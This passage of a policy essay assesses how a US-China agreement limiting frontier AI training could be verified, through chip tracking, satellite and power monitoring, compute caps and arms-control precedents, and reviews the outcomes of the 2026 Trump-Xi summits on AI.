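| Satellite images | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Smaller or disguised sites | Yes |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | What the power is for | Yes |
| Reports of training runs | Runs that developers admit to | Runs they hide or split up | Yes, but without independent checks |
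| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and whether anyone has tampered with them | Other sites, and work between visits | Yes in other industries, but AI has no international inspectorate |
| Sensors, network taps and meters in chips | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Secret sites | Mostly still research |
| Evaluators inside companies | What a model can do and how the company uses it | Models the company hides | In a limited, voluntary form |
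| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Anything that people know | Small, loyal teams | Yes |

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work technically, but they don't address legal and commercial obstacles or how the two powers would check each other's enforcement.

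Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each, although many of the missing chips may belong to small, obscure buyers.

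Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a coded question and time its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain secure hardware that could give the answers.

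Only satellites and spies can look for secret sites without the other side's permission. A data centre is usually identifiable by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

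Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. They warn that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips, or possibly 100,000, though that would be difficult.

Electricity records become less useful for finding data centres below about the same size. AI training draws steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 chips need, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power too.

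### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest way to find out about large training runs is to make developers report them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report runs above a threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both relied on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A developer could also split a run into pieces below the threshold. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which someone could in theory disguise as 58 separate runs of 10²².

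Inspectors could test a developer's report by repeating some of the work. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen intervals on a computer that both sides trusted and check whether they got the same result. Power sensors would show roughly how much work the chips had done, so a developer couldn't leave half of it out of the report.

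Software can also guess from power use and network traffic whether a cluster is training a model. It was right 95% of the time in tests where the operator cooperated, but Ansari found no systematic tests against an operator who was trying to fool it.

Of the 20 verification methods Ansari rates, the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include meters built into chips and a secure way to repeat training. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the companies started now, enough chips would have meters by 2032 at the earliest, and many leaders of frontier companies expect to have superintelligence by then.

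An agreement made before then would have to work with existing chips. Baker and colleagues see this as an advantage of external devices, because inspectors could attach some of them to chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to use the data entering and leaving a cluster as evidence of what the cluster did. It explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work.

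### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

Some rules, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, have little to do with how many operations a chip performs. A power meter could not show whether a company had used a new model to build a better one before the period ended, but an evaluator with an employee's access might be able to find out.

Such access is already hard to get at home, and between rivals it would be much harder. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek giving Americans free access to its offices, or OpenAI doing the same for Chinese officials. Ansari describes a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level is meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors, and it includes surprise visits and taking chips apart. The scheme's designers think this level isn't yet feasible.

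Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready. States have used both before, and neither requires new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other side's consent, but a government may struggle to convince third countries of what its spies have found without revealing how they found it.

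All of these methods rely on a forbidden project having staff. If AI systems take over AI research, a secret project could need far fewer people, and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Coups are difficult partly because they also need "many hands", which AI could replace too.

### How cheaper training weakens limits on compute

Whether inspectors could catch a secret site in time depends heavily on where an agreement sets the limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would cap training runs. The lowest cap is 10²⁴ operations, in MIRI's draft treaty, another is 10²⁵, and two are 10²⁷. Assuming that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a secret site running at full speed would reach those caps in the following times:

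| Cap | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | Over 300 years | 32 years | 3 years |

Real training is less efficient, so it might take two or three times as long. Even so, a state could exceed the lowest cap in less than a year with a container of chips that satellites would not detect. MIRI's draft therefore depends on gathering nearly all the chips into monitored sites before anyone hides them. A cap of 10²⁷ would be far easier to police, but higher caps restrain developers less, and this one is about 50 times what the largest Chinese training runs have used.

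Better algorithms make verification harder every year. If they keep cutting the computing power needed to train a model threefold each year, as they have recently, a model that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. If automated research made the annual gain tenfold, those reductions would take one year and two years. The parties to an agreement could lower its cap to keep up, but the secret sites inspectors had to find would shrink at the same pace.

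Developers can get around a cap in other ways. Ansari notes that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. Giving a model more time to think can also make it more capable without extra training. Developers have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

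Limits on AI self-improvement would also be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, so that people can still run existing models but can't train large new ones. But people could still use existing models to do AI research. In power or network measurements, a thousand automated researchers could look much like a thousand ordinary customers using a model. Inspectors would have to read what the models write to tell the difference, and this is what a company or a government would least want a rival to see.

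### What inspectors might learn

Inspections could expose AI developers' secrets. A model's weights would be much easier to steal than a missile, and someone who copied them would have nearly the whole product. Baker and colleagues also list algorithms, training data and users' data among the secrets at risk. Similar worries have blocked inspections before. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

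Engineers can reduce this risk by building a sealed device that would compare a company's records with what its chips did and tell inspectors only whether they matched. Both sides would have to examine the device closely, since either might suspect the other of secretly designing it to spy. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. A complete list of a country's data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

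Verification could also give China access to better chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how exported chips were used, it might not need to ban their sale to whole countries. Beijing might still refuse, since it discouraged purchases of the H200 even without such checks.

### What arms control suggests

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority control over dangerous nuclear work, with inspections everywhere and punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, wanted the weapons banned first and didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory. Amodei's plan for AI is politically much like this, because the side that is behind would again be asked to accept limits while the leader keeps its advantage. The technology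 is less similar, because satellites and other sensors can now do some of what only inspectors could do in 1946.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded much better. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. People who want an "IAEA for AI" would track chips the way the agency tracks uranium and plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, reports one researcher's view that checking AI could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification if it focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods early.

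However, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the strongest powers keep their weapons, whereas an agreement on AI would have to bind the two countries furthest ahead. The IAEA has also struggled to find secret sites. Iraq ran a hidden weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared facilities, and the programme's full extent emerged only after the Gulf War. Inspectors got wider powers as a result, but there might not be time to fix an AI agreement after a similar failure.

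The American and Soviet missile treaties bound the two strongest powers. The first agreements, in the 1970s, limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar one that the treaty allowed, without opening the missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how this was solved with a detector that could distinguish the two by the neutrons they gave off.

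Nuclear inspectors can use neutron detectors to check for warheads, but researchers can't yet look inside an AI model and show, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it is dangerous. A small violation may also matter more with AI. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, but if superintelligence does give its owner a decisive advantage, one hidden project could be enough to gain it.

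The most worrying precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. Western governments suspected this, especially after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's true scale only when senior scientists defected around the end of the Cold War.

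AI research is more like biology than missile-building, because the same equipment can be used for permitted and forbidden work and the results are easy to copy. Today's large training runs are easier to detect than a laboratory, but that advantage will mostly disappear if training becomes cheap enough to need only one shipping container of equipment. The Soviet biological weapons programme also suggests caution about relying on whistleblowers, who revealed it only after it had been running for well over a decade.

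### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's State Council described the talks as "in-depth, professional and constructive", but they produced no agreement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady its overall relationship with the United States, which was more interested in managing particular risks. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

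Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that both countries worry that terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse the technology.

The September summit in Washington produced two official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words. The most visible difference is that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump,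 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

An incident channel could be useful because one side might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, as one Chinese expert cited by the newsletter aisafetychina warns. But neither text commits anyone to building less powerful systems or building them more slowly. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks stressed human control instead.

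The results on AI from the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are less certain because most of what we know about them comes from American officials talking to the press. In the official Chinese account, as the Global Times (2026) reported it, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions no military rule and no new agreement on AI.

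The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, since an inspector who examined a drone couldn't tell whether a human would make the decision in a war.

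Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change of tone from September, when he dismissed calls for a slowdown. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he wants a private arrangement with Xi and no international body.

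The United States took the most concrete AI measure of that week on its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with American headquarters are exempt. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The controls may slow Chinese AI, but nothing the two governments have announced together limits how fast either develops AI.

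### Whether the talks could lead to limits

In late November it was still unclear how the incident channel would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips, because China saw an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

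Some specialists want talks between the US and China to stay modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose exchanging technical advice on matters such as cybersecurity and the reliability of AI systems, without discussing export controls or seeking anything like an arms-control deal. They also want both sides to send technical experts along with senior officials, and cite the stalled Geneva talks as a warning. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on an existing naval safety forum and find that American and Chinese officials can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

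This is sensible advice for keeping the talks going, and officials who know each other might find it easier to negotiate limits later. But a dialogue can also last for years because neither side has to give anything up.

Wider efforts have the same weakness. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside tests "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The American president had rejected the idea of global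 rules four days earlier.

### Whether an agreement would restrain power at home

Of the topics the two governments discussed in 2026, human involvement in military decisions is the closest to the problem of concentrated power. But a rule requiring human involvement would still allow one leader to give every order personally. To prevent that, the rule would need something like Forethought's requirement that several people approve an order, and those people couldn't all answer to the same person.

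A treaty on compute might restrain leaders more, partly by accident. Foreign inspectors would be among the few observers a president couldn't dismiss. If he ordered a secret training run in a monitored data centre, they would have a good chance of noticing. But they would report to a foreign government or an international body, which might prefer to bargain over the discovery instead of warning the public. A leader could also seize power using models the treaty allowed, without breaking its rules.

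Governments could draft an agreement with this danger in mind. Baker and colleagues think the rules inspectors could eventually check include requirements to disclose every frontier model publicly and to share access to the best ones internationally. Either would make it harder for an executive or an official to keep the strongest AI to himself. Inspectors would check these rules much as they would check a cap on training, by confirming that the declared models account for all the computing done on the chips. Neither rule appears in the September texts.

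Systems for verifying an agreement could also concentrate power. Ansari reports warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register of chips. Baker and colleagues worry that verification could centralise information and control, and they propose monitoring only very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Those safeguards matter most for remote off switches, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had to switch them off itself. With a switch in every chip, an administration could have shut them down without the company's help, and could also shut down a newspaper's or an opponent's computers. If using the switch required the consent of both the US and Chinese governments, a president couldn't use it alone against critics at home, but Americans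 would then be relying partly on the Chinese government to protect them from their own.
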